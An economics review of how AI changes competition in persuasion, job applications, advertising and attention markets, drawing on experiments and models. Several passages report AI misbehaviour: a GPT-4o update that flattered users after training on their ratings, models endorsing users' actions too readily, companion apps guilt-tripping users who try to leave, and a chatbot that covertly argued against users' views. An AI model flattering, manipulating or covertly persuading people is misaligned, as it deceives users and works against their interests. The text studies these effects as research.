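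Hackenburg and colleagues think that if both sides had the best AI systems, power could shift to the companies that supply them, since those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones, and that voters could end up better informed if AI is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces. The experiments don't test any of this, because each conversation had only one persuader.

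Two sides that both use AI might not be evenly matched, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A campaign whose opponent had a better model would be at a disadvantage, like the mattress firm with the higher costs.

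### Why eight weeks of covert persuasion did so little

In November 2026, a field experiment appeared to produce the opposite result (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

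Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Both studies can be right. The open conversation had a large effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations did, though the 21 points and their 12.9 points are not directly comparable because the first is a share of people and the second is a position on a scale. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user brought up the policy, and it probably had to argue more briefly to stay unnoticed.

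*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversations, so their study mainly measures acceptance. If a real campaign got 5% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot and moved each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points. If the effect faded as it did in the follow-up, only 0.1 points would be left months later.

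Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That is a good argument about politics, which many people would rather not discuss with a chatbot, but it is weaker for shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy has already raised the subject, and sponsored recommendations had a large effect on people choosing ebooks. The argument also implies that rivals with persuasive AI will compete harder for people's time, since each conversation is worth more to them.

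Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can get persuasive AI, but finds no evidence that it is changing minds outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence.

But if both sides had very persuasive AI, they might win over equal numbers of people, leaving election results and opinion polls the same as if AI persuaded nobody. The covert experiment makes it more likely that AI is reaching too few people, though it tested only one way of reaching them.

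### When people hear from AIs on both sides

Many experiments with opposing AIs let each person hear only one of them. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had voters chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. A bot that agreed with someone strengthened the view they already had. Opinions might therefore polarise if people mostly chose the bot on their own side, or converge if campaigns mostly reached their opponents' supporters. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because the researchers assigned the bots at random.

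The closest thing to a two-sided test comes from research on AI safety. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a factual question and a person decides who is right. Researchers compare this with a single AI advocate, which argues for the false answer about half the time. Two recent studies found that debates helped and single advocates didn't:

| Share of correct answers, before → after | Two opposing AIs | One AI advocate |
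|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results are from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 68 people judged claims in 448 sessions of each type, with GPT-4o as the persuader. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical.

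When a single AI argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the correct one, it changed their mind in about half of the sessions. It succeeded in about three-quarters of the sessions in which it argued for the truth to someone who had started out wrong. The AI was therefore more persuasive when arguing for the truth, even without an opponent, but not by enough to make up for the sessions in which it argued for a falsehood.

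Debate reduced this persuasion but did not eliminate it. People with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debates, compared with 38% of sessions with one AI. For sceptics the figures were 28% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people changed their answer in debates, they tended to move towards the truth. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one AI.

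The debates didn't drive the two groups apart either. Both became about seven percentage points more accurate. This is only limited evidence about polarisation, because people can agree that cloth masks block less than surgical ones and still disagree about whether anyone should have to wear one.

The science and technology results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and the topics included supersonic aircraft. The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people read a debate in this part of the study. Their accuracy started below 50%, so some of the gain could come from people guessing again, and their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance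 for a group that size. Accuracy also rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, but that result wasn't significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

When weaker language models judged the debates instead of people, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to become less so. Hearing both sides may therefore protect shoppers less when an AI agent does the listening for them.

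*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a different result with older AI. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate between AIs and 80% after hearing from one. Those models defended false answers so badly that judges did better when a single AI argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Adding an AI opponent may be more useful now that one AI can mislead people convincingly.

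Outside experiments, people often hear one side long before the other. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and a later correction reversed the increase. This suggests that a reply can undo a misleading message if it reaches the same people. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, so AI companies could prevent some of the harm without waiting for the other side to respond.

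A rival can also attack the AI's credibility instead of answering its arguments. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief about economic policy in conversations with 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the AI was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, which helped preserve the mistaken belief. Two campaigns that discredited each other's AI this way could cancel out each other's influence and leave voters knowing less.

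None of these experiments adequately tests rival AI campaigns. The debates gave both sides equal space and a reader who had agreed to hear them out. One debater always defended the correct answer, which helps meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition for competition to reveal the truth. Two real campaigns may both want to omit the same awkward fact, and many political questions have no correct answer. A better test would randomly assign voters or shoppers to hear from no AI, one side's AI or both sides' AIs, and let them ignore the messages. It would measure what people chose, what they learned and how much each side spent to reach them.

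## Markets where AI tools have spread: job applications and automated advertising

Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for small jobs such as building a web page, is one of the best places to see what happens when many rivals get the same persuasive tool. Workers reply to a job post with a price and a short letter, and the employer usually picks one worker or none. On April 19, 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that generates the letter from the job post. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

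Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September of that year. Of the workers with access to a button that generated cover letters with AI, 65% tried it, and 17% of all letters after the launch were generated this way. Over three-quarters of those letters were sent within a minute. The researchers measured how well a letter was tailored to a job by comparing its words with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words.

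They then compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Using the tool improved tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and having access to it helped the weakest writers most. Access also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact the worker, from 7.4% to about 7.8%. This increase is a fragile result, because it would disappear if contact rates in the two groups had already been following slightly different trends.

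Before the launch, workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to hear from employers and to get job offers. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and being contacted was 52% weaker, and the link with offers had disappeared. Even in letters written without the button, tailoring lost about a third of its advantage. Other applicants' use of the tool therefore seems to have hurt people who still wrote their own letters, though some of the letters written without the button may have come from ChatGPT.

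Employers paid more attention to workers' past reviews instead, which favours established workers over newcomers. Neither wages nor the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work changed noticeably. The tool therefore didn't create more work, and any extra jobs its users won would probably have gone to other applicants.

### Quicker applications, but more of them

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) covers a longer period on the same site. It compares 33,000 coding jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,000 posted between then and July 2024. A language model graded the applicants' letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task. The site's click records showed how long workers took between opening a job post and applying.

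| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |

A "better letter" here is one that scores one standard deviation higher. The last two figures in the "After" column cover only the period from late March 2024 onward.

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. Each application took less time, but applicants together spent roughly 60% more time competing for each job. The estimate is rough because the click records lack a usable time for about 30% of applications. Employers probably had more to read too. The average letter was 24% longer, and Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12.

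In contest models, making effort easier doesn't by itself raise total spending, but adding rivals does. The number of different people applying for these jobs rose by 46%. AI may have attracted some of the new applicants by making it easier to apply, but a shortage of work elsewhere could have too. Cui and colleagues found no large increase in applications after the site launched its button, perhaps because the site limits how many each member can send.

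Before ChatGPT, better letters predicted which workers would finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards they no longer did. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this, but employers can't see how long it took. Among letters written with the site's own tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. In the signalling models, strong candidates can respond to an easier test by doing more, but here the letter largely stopped distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones.

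### Time saved and information lost

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters took no effort to write and carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from the prices workers asked and the time they spent applying, without any test of their coding. Letters still had some value in 2024, so the simulation shows a larger change than had happened by then.

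Employers lost information in the simulation but were very slightly better off, because the average winning price fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled when they had to compete on price alone. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent any time writing. Workers and employers together were about 1% worse off.

The time saved was small partly because these letters took less than two minutes to begin with. If applicants normally spent a weekend on each application, the time saved might be worth more than the lost information. But the simulation keeps the number of applicants the same, so it leaves out the time people spend on extra applications.

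Reviews may not replace much of the information about ability that employers lost. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reviews and the other visible characteristics in their model explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Yet the share of jobs completed was only 1% lower after ChatGPT's release. Employers may have lost less than the model implies, or AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

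### How an automated advertising campaign works

Advertising platforms now offer to run most of a campaign for the advertiser. With Google's Performance Max, as Qiu and Mei describe it, the advertiser sets a goal and budget and supplies text and pictures. Google handles the bidding and decides where the adverts appear. Meta's Advantage+ does much the same on Facebook and Instagram.

Suppose one of the mattress firms makes $100 on each sale before advertising costs. The system produces several versions of an advert from the firm's material, often with AI-written text. When someone opens Instagram, the system uses data about that person to predict how likely they are to buy after seeing each version. If the best version has one chance in 5,000 of leading to a sale, showing it is worth two cents to the firm. The system uses that value to bid against other advertisers in an automatic auction.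 It then records who clicked or bought, updates its predictions and moves money towards the versions and people that seem to do best.

With automated advertising, a firm may never choose an audience or write a headline. It relies on the platform to spend its money well, although the platform earns more when the firm spends more. A system that learns only from recorded sales can repeat eBay's mistake of paying to advertise to regular customers who would have bought anyway.

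### Lower budgets, more adverts or higher prices?

Auctions can pass much of AI's benefit to the platform. Suppose showing someone an advert is worth 2 cents to one mattress firm and 1.8 cents to another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the first firm pays the platform 1.8 cents and gains 0.2 cents.

If only the first firm gets an AI tool that makes its adverts 10% more effective, the view is worth 2.2 cents to it. It still pays 1.8 cents, so its gain doubles to 0.4 cents. Once the other firm has the tool too, it bids 1.98 cents and the first firm's gain falls to 0.22 cents. The platform now gets 90% of the extra value. This assumes that the number of advert slots doesn't change.

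Meta publishes figures on the number of adverts it shows and their average price. The year-on-year changes in the table come from PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025), Meta's results for 2025, Meta's first-quarter results (2026), Meta's second-quarter results (2026) and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

| Quarter | Adverts shown | Average price per advert |
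|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | +14% | +10% |
| October–December 2025 | +18% | +6% |
| January–March 2026 | +19% | +12% |
| April–June 2026 | +14% | +12% |
| July–September 2026 | +10% | +14% |

Advertisers as a group haven't used AI to cut what they pay Meta. They bought more adverts and paid more for each one, so Meta's advertising revenue in the latest quarter was $63.1 billion, 26% higher than a year before. The number of adverts per person also rose by roughly 11% in that quarter, because the number of adverts grew faster than the audience. An average of 3.6 billion people a day used Meta's apps in June 2026, only 3% more than a year earlier.

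A higher price per advert can leave the price per sale unchanged. If an advert costs 14% more and is 14% more likely to lead to a sale, the advertiser pays the same for each customer. According to EconoTimes, Meta said that businesses following its AI assistant's advice got nearly 5% more conversions (sales or other results they wanted) at the same cost per conversion. They also increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't use the advice. Getting 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion should require only 5% more spending, so the two figures may come from different comparisons.

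Neither figure suggests that these businesses used AI to spend less on adverts. But businesses that choose to follow the advice may already be growing faster than others. The comparison also doesn't show whether their extra customers came from competitors or would have bought without an advert.

Meta didn't say how much of its revenue growth came from AI. Some of the money may have moved from television or other websites, and inflation and new advertisers could also have raised the total. Better recommendations can keep people on Instagram for longer, which creates more places for adverts even if the adverts don't improve. These changes happened together, so Meta's totals don't show how much each contributed.

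Meta's accounts also don't show what businesses saved elsewhere. A firm that stops paying an agency $50,000 a year and spends another $30,000 on Instagram has cut its marketing budget by $20,000, but Meta's figures show only the $30,000 increase. Firms could also use what they save on writing adverts to make more versions, as advertisers did in the trial of Meta's text generator. To find out whether AI has raised total marketing spending, researchers would need firms' complete marketing budgets, including staff and agencies, and a comparison group of firms that got the tools later for reasons unrelated to their sales.

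### When a payment becomes a real cost

The mattress firms' campaigns use up work, computing and the time people spend looking at adverts they don't want. The money the firms pay Meta is a transfer, which isn't wasteful in itself.

A transfer can still lead to real spending if platforms compete for the money. According to Meta's third-quarter results (2026), revenue rose $13.4 billion from a year earlier and costs rose $20.9 billion. About $9.9 billion of the cost increase was a charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, which is also a transfer. Without that charge, costs rose $11.0 billion, or 82 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

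Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta also spent $34.9 billion on equipment, buildings and other long-lasting assets in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The $34.9 billion was $2.1 billion more than the cash its business brought in. Gerut describes Meta as racing Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI to build the most advanced models.

This spending uses real resources, but not all of it is a cost of advertising or a waste, because it also pays for free services and for AI that people may find useful. In the sense of the contest models, it is wasteful only to the extent that it moves users and advertisers between platforms without giving them anything better. Company accounts don't report that share separately.

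### Adverts arrive in chatbots

Chatbots have given advertisers another place to compete. Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

| Service | What the company said about adverts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled adverts below answers, for some users on its Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Adverts below answers, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
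| Google AI Overviews | Adverts above or below the AI summary, and within it in some countries |
| Meta AI | No mention of paid places in chats, but conversations may affect which adverts people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Sellers can't pay to appear among its related products |
| Claude | No adverts or sponsored links, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

OpenAI said that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It sells them through a second-price auction that also weighs each advert's relevance to the conversation, and advertisers can pay per view or per click. Google and Microsoft mostly fill their new advertising spaces beside AI answers from existing campaigns, including Performance Max, so a business may start advertising there without planning a separate campaign.

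Qiu and Mei found no publicly available service that openly sold advertising space within the text of a chatbot's answer, though researchers have designed auctions to sell it. The placement matters because people often fail to notice adverts written into a reply, according to the experiments Qiu and Mei cite. A labelled advert below the reply is much easier to ignore.

New advertising space in ChatGPT could lower advertising prices elsewhere by giving businesses more places to advertise. But it could also lead companies to spend defensively, as they do when they buy adverts on searches for their own names. If ChatGPT recommends one firm's mattress, a rival may buy the advert underneath, and the first firm may then pay to keep the rival out.

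Meta sells adverts, but it has also named fees on purchases made through its Muse personal agents as a possible source of income. EconoTimes reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up the agents in the first six weeks, and that shopping was their most common use. If the fees varied between sellers, Meta would have a reason to favour some products over others, even without showing an advert.

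Refusing adverts removes one such conflict of interest, but sellers still have a reason to compete for a place in the answer. A mattress firm that can't pay Claude for a recommendation could pay someone to rewrite its website in the hope of getting one. A payment for an advert is mostly a transfer, whereas rewriting pages uses people's time, so an advert-free chatbot could in principle cause more real waste. How much sellers spend on rewriting will depend on how well it works, and the evidence is mixed. Qiu and Mei cite research showing that it can make a source more visible in AI answers and increase a product's sales to shopping agents, but in C-SEO Bench it rarely brought a significant improvement.

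## Competition for users' time: models, ranking experiments and users' own valuations

Someone who spends an hour on Instagram can't spend it on TikTok, a book or sleep. People can also read only so many messages, so each extra one makes the others harder to notice, and its sender doesn't bear that loss. Economists compare attention to a fishery that is open to everyone, where each fisher ignores how their catch leaves fewer fish for the rest.

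### How cheap messages crowd each other out

In *Information Congestion* (2008), Anderson and de Palma turned this comparison into a model of junk mail, spam and sales calls. To illustrate how crowded attention can get, they cite a survey in which the ratings company Nielsen phoned people who were watching television and called them back later that evening. Fewer than 15% could name an advert from the last break.

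In the model, many firms can each send one message to the same person. They sell unrelated products, so they never take sales from each other and compete only to be read. Rank the firms by profit, with θ running from 0 for the most profitable to 1 for the least, and let π(θ) be what a firm earns on average if the person reads its message. Sending a message costs γ. If a fraction n of the firms send one and the person reads a fraction φ, picked at random because the envelopes look alike, each message has a φ/n chance of being read. Firms keep sending until the last one only breaks even:

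(φ/n) × π(n) = γ

The person keeps reading until one more message would take up as much time as the average message is worth:

marginal cost of reading = average benefit of the messages received

To see what cheaper messages do, suppose that 1,000 firms could write to someone each month. The most profitable earns $1 if she reads its message, and the figure falls evenly to zero for the last firm. Each message is worth 40% as much to her as to its sender. The 100th message she reads costs her 10 cents' worth of time, the 200th costs 20 cents' worth, and so on. If AI then cuts the cost of sending a message from 30 cents to 6 cents, the two equations give these results:

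| | 30 cents a message | 6 cents a message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 500 | 800 |
| Messages read | 300 | 240 |
| Firms' profit after sending costs | $75 | $96 |
| Reader's gain after the cost of her time | $45 | $29 |
| Total | $120 | $125 |

If nobody had changed their behaviour, the firms would have saved $120. The total gain is only about $5, because the 300 new messages come from the firms with the least to offer. These messages lower the average value of her mail, so she reads less of it and misses more of the good ones.

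A tax of 24 cents a message would bring the number sent back to 500. The total gain, including the tax revenue, would rise to $240, nearly twice the gain without the tax, but the firms would be worse off unless they got some of the revenue back. Anderson and de Palma prove that a small tax always raises the total gain in this model when some messages go unread. If messages in this example cost more than about 67 cents each to send, the recipient would read every one and be willing to read more. Firms would then send too few because they ignore what she gains, and a subsidy would help.

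Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, pointed out that a charge also moves the work of sorting messages from the reader to the senders, who already know what the messages contain. Bill Gates once suggested postage of a penny or less per email for this reason. But a charge discourages messages that earn little for the sender, and some of these may be worth a lot to the reader. The example avoids this problem only because the messages worth most to firms are also worth most to the reader.

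AI could also reduce the work of reading messages. If an assistant read all her messages at no cost and reliably passed on the useful ones, firms would send 940 messages in this example, and the total gain would be about $640. Shopping agents that favour whatever is at the top of the page are not yet that reliable, but the example shows that the total gain depends heavily on whether AI helps senders or readers more.

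The crowding in this model comes from competition in the sense that each firm ignores the others, but it also requires a mailbox that nobody controls. A television channel, by contrast, limits its advertising breaks because too many adverts drive viewers away. But Persson (2013) showed in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* that a single supplier may overload people on purpose, and that competing suppliers can leave them knowing less.

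### Why ranking by engagement rewards quality and clickbait together

Most social network companies choose which posts to show first by predicting engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies and time spent. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what happens when the people who make the posts respond to this ranking.

Each creator chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put in a post. Both increase engagement, but users like quality and dislike clickbait, and they leave if a post is worth less to them than whatever else they could be doing. Take one of the model's simplest versions, with invented numbers:

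value to the user = 1 + quality − clickbait/2

engagement = quality + clickbait

In one example, each point of quality costs a creator $1, each point of clickbait costs 10 cents, and the creator earns $10 if the platform shows the post. Adding clickbait is the cheapest way to raise engagement, but without any quality, the user will tolerate only two points of it. Beyond that, the creator has to add a point of quality for every two points of clickbait to keep the user from leaving. A creator who spends $5 ends up with 10 points of clickbait and 4 of quality, and the post is worth nothing to the user.

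The best-made posts therefore also have the most clickbait. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would have no reason to spend money on quality or clickbait, and the user would see plain posts worth 1. So a ranking that rewards quality can be worse for users than no ranking, and it also wastes the creators' spending. Ranking by quality alone would be much better, but platforms usually can't observe quality directly.

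The same formulas show the effect of cheaper production. If AI made clickbait free, a creator with $5 to spend would raise quality from 4 points to 5 and clickbait from 10 to 12. If AI instead halved the cost of both, the creator could afford about twice as much of each. In either case, the post would still be worth nothing to the user. This resembles Tullock's contest, where cheaper messages lead to more messages and leave the rivals no better off.

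The harm in this model comes from competition between creators on one platform, not between platforms. If a rival platform had better posts, users could leave, and creators would have to offer more to keep them. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that a platform ranking by engagement may struggle to keep its users in the long run. This assumes that people can tell when a post isn't worth their time, which is doubtful for videos designed to be hard to stop watching.

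Immorlica and colleagues tested whether angrier tweets also got more likes. The correlation was positive but small, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in feeds sorted by time. This correlation is also weak evidence about quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

The tweets came from an experiment, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), that compared Twitter's ranking with its users' own opinions. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter regularly. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then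 rated the tweets from both lists in random order, with no labels showing which list each tweet came from.

| Engagement ranking compared with latest tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
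| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own trials had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users liked the tweets it chose only slightly better than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political choices less. This is good evidence that time spent poorly measures what people want from political posts. For other tweets, the ranking seems to have done no harm by users' own standards, and perhaps a little good.

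Ranking posts by what people say they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues reranked each person's tweets by how much that person wanted to see them, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this problem. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

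The experiment measured immediate reactions to a few tweets. A larger trial by Guess and colleagues, published later in 2023, changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked users' feeds and surveyed those users between two weeks and three months after the trial started. According to Milli and colleagues, the change had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. This makes a large, lasting effect on individual users less likely.

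Neither study could measure how rankings change what people post, because changing the ranking for a few thousand readers leaves every writer's incentives almost the same. If angry tweets get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, and these will also appear in feeds sorted by time. El and Zou found a small example of this kind of learning in a simulated social media task, where training on an audience's likes made one model's posts less truthful.

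These experiments also don't show that competition made Twitter choose its ranking. An ad-funded company with no rivals would also want people to stay longer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to see whether platforms rely more on engagement to rank posts when a competitor such as TikTok arrives.

### Students who would pay to shut down TikTok

People may also use a product because everyone else does, even though they would prefer that nobody used it. Such a product is called a collective trap. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for one through experiments with American college students in the summer of 2023, which included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

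The researchers first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer offered an amount, then raised or lowered it after each answer until it had narrowed the figure to a $20 range. The researchers explained that they would later pick one student from each university and draw a payment at random. If the payment was at least what the student had asked for, the student would receive it and give up the app. Otherwise, nothing would happen. The student's answer affected whether they got the deal but not how much they were paid, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

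The next question was the same, except that the researchers would already have asked the other participating students at the university to quit for money. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and having all the participants quit, themselves included. This time they could also offer to give up money to make it happen. On average, current users gave these answers:

| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
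|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required if others had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

By these figures, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody at the university used the app. Someone who quit alone would lose another $55 and end up $79 worse off. So everyone stays, just as both mattress firms buy the AI tool, even though the average user would be better off if they all stopped. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using apps they wished didn't exist. It was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

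Students who didn't use the apps were even keener for others to quit. In a 2023 draft of the study, they would have paid an average of $67 for this on TikTok and $39 on Instagram, though the Instagram average comes from only 25 people. Some may feel left out, but others may simply dislike the apps.

Studies of Facebook have found that people put a high value on their accounts, much as these students did when they had to quit alone. These studies measure what one person would lose by leaving while everyone else stays, which is the reverse of a one-adopter effect. They can't show whether users as a group are better off, though they are often cited as evidence that free online services bring large benefits that GDP leaves out. The measure could still be fair for services whose value doesn't depend on who else uses them. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, students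 still wanted to be paid for everyone to give up the apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The maps result also makes it less likely that the wording of the questions produced the trap. But the value students put on maps fell significantly when the question changed from quitting alone to everyone quitting. One reason could be that the researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required to quit. Choosing a shutdown therefore also gave classmates money, which might have made it attractive for reasons unrelated to TikTok.

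The study's participants were also unusual. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to the part of the study that involved quitting, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Nearly three-quarters of the users who took part were women, and all the participants were students aged 18 to 30. Older people may care less about missing out and may use these apps more for news or entertainment.

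Students may not have taken the final question entirely seriously. The researchers would carry out the mass shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and Instagram users put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were keener on a shutdown, which suggests that doubts weren't inflating the result. Wanting a month's break together is also different from wishing that an app had never existed. Asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Instagram is the bigger trap by this measure, although the payments point to TikTok.

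The evidence is therefore fairly strong that quitting alone is much worse for these students than quitting together, but weaker on whether they would be better off without the apps. The result for Instagram is especially uncertain because users would have paid only $6 on average for everyone to quit, and most would have paid nothing. The amounts also changed between drafts. In the 2023 version, TikTok users required $59 to quit alone and would have paid $28 for everyone to quit. These changes matter for Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy, which uses valuations from this study.

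Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this kind of trap can arise even when a platform has no competitors, because the pressure comes from other users. They think it's unclear whether more separate platforms would help. A company can make the trap worse by putting people who stay out at a greater disadvantage. For example, TikTok hides the comments on its videos from people without an account, and X hides full threads.

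If the main problem is that people can't quit together, they might benefit from help doing so, such as an agreement among students to stay off an app in the evenings. Some members of the research team founded a company, Nomo, to organise such breaks, so they have a financial interest in this solution.

### Chatbots that flatter and companions that won't say goodbye

Someone who stops using a chatbot doesn't lose touch with friends, so the fear of missing out should matter less than it does for social media. People may still feel they have to use AI because others do. On Freelancer.com, applicants who wrote their own letters lost much of the advantage that a well-tailored letter used to bring. But nobody has asked them whether they would prefer that no applicant had the AI writing tool.

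Chatbots can also hold people's attention with flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This resembles what happens in Immorlica and colleagues' model, because OpenAI rewarded a measure of approval and got more of whatever raised that measure.

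In one respect flattery is a harder problem than clickbait, because people like it and so have less reason to leave a company whose models flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict left people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

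Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have used cruder methods. In another 2025 paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In about 40% of them, the companion tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

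Both studies show that a company can get people to use its product more, at least for a while, by giving them something that may be bad for them. They don't show that companies do this because of competition, since a monopolist paid by the minute would have the same incentive. Competition could even discourage it. OpenAI had to worry that annoyed users would go elsewhere, and an app that makes people feel manipulated may lose them to a more pleasant one. Competition is more likely to discourage guilt trips, which people notice and resent, than to discourage flattery.

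Having several AI services to choose from doesn't guarantee users a good result, even if they always pick the one that suits them best. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) modelled services that compete for users by choosing which company's AI model to offer. One example has two services, two models and two equally large groups of users. Each service picks a different model, so each group gets one that suits it, and users' average satisfaction is 0.85 on a scale where higher is better. When a third model that does fairly well with everyone becomes available, both services switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, the numbers are invented and the example doesn't involve flattery, but it shows how competition can make services more alike and leave people with less common tastes worse off.

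### How much AI-made content reaches people

AI also adds to the amount that people have to sort through. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, modelled this as a kind of pollution. A product of quality q at price p is worth this much to a buyer who values quality at θ:

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

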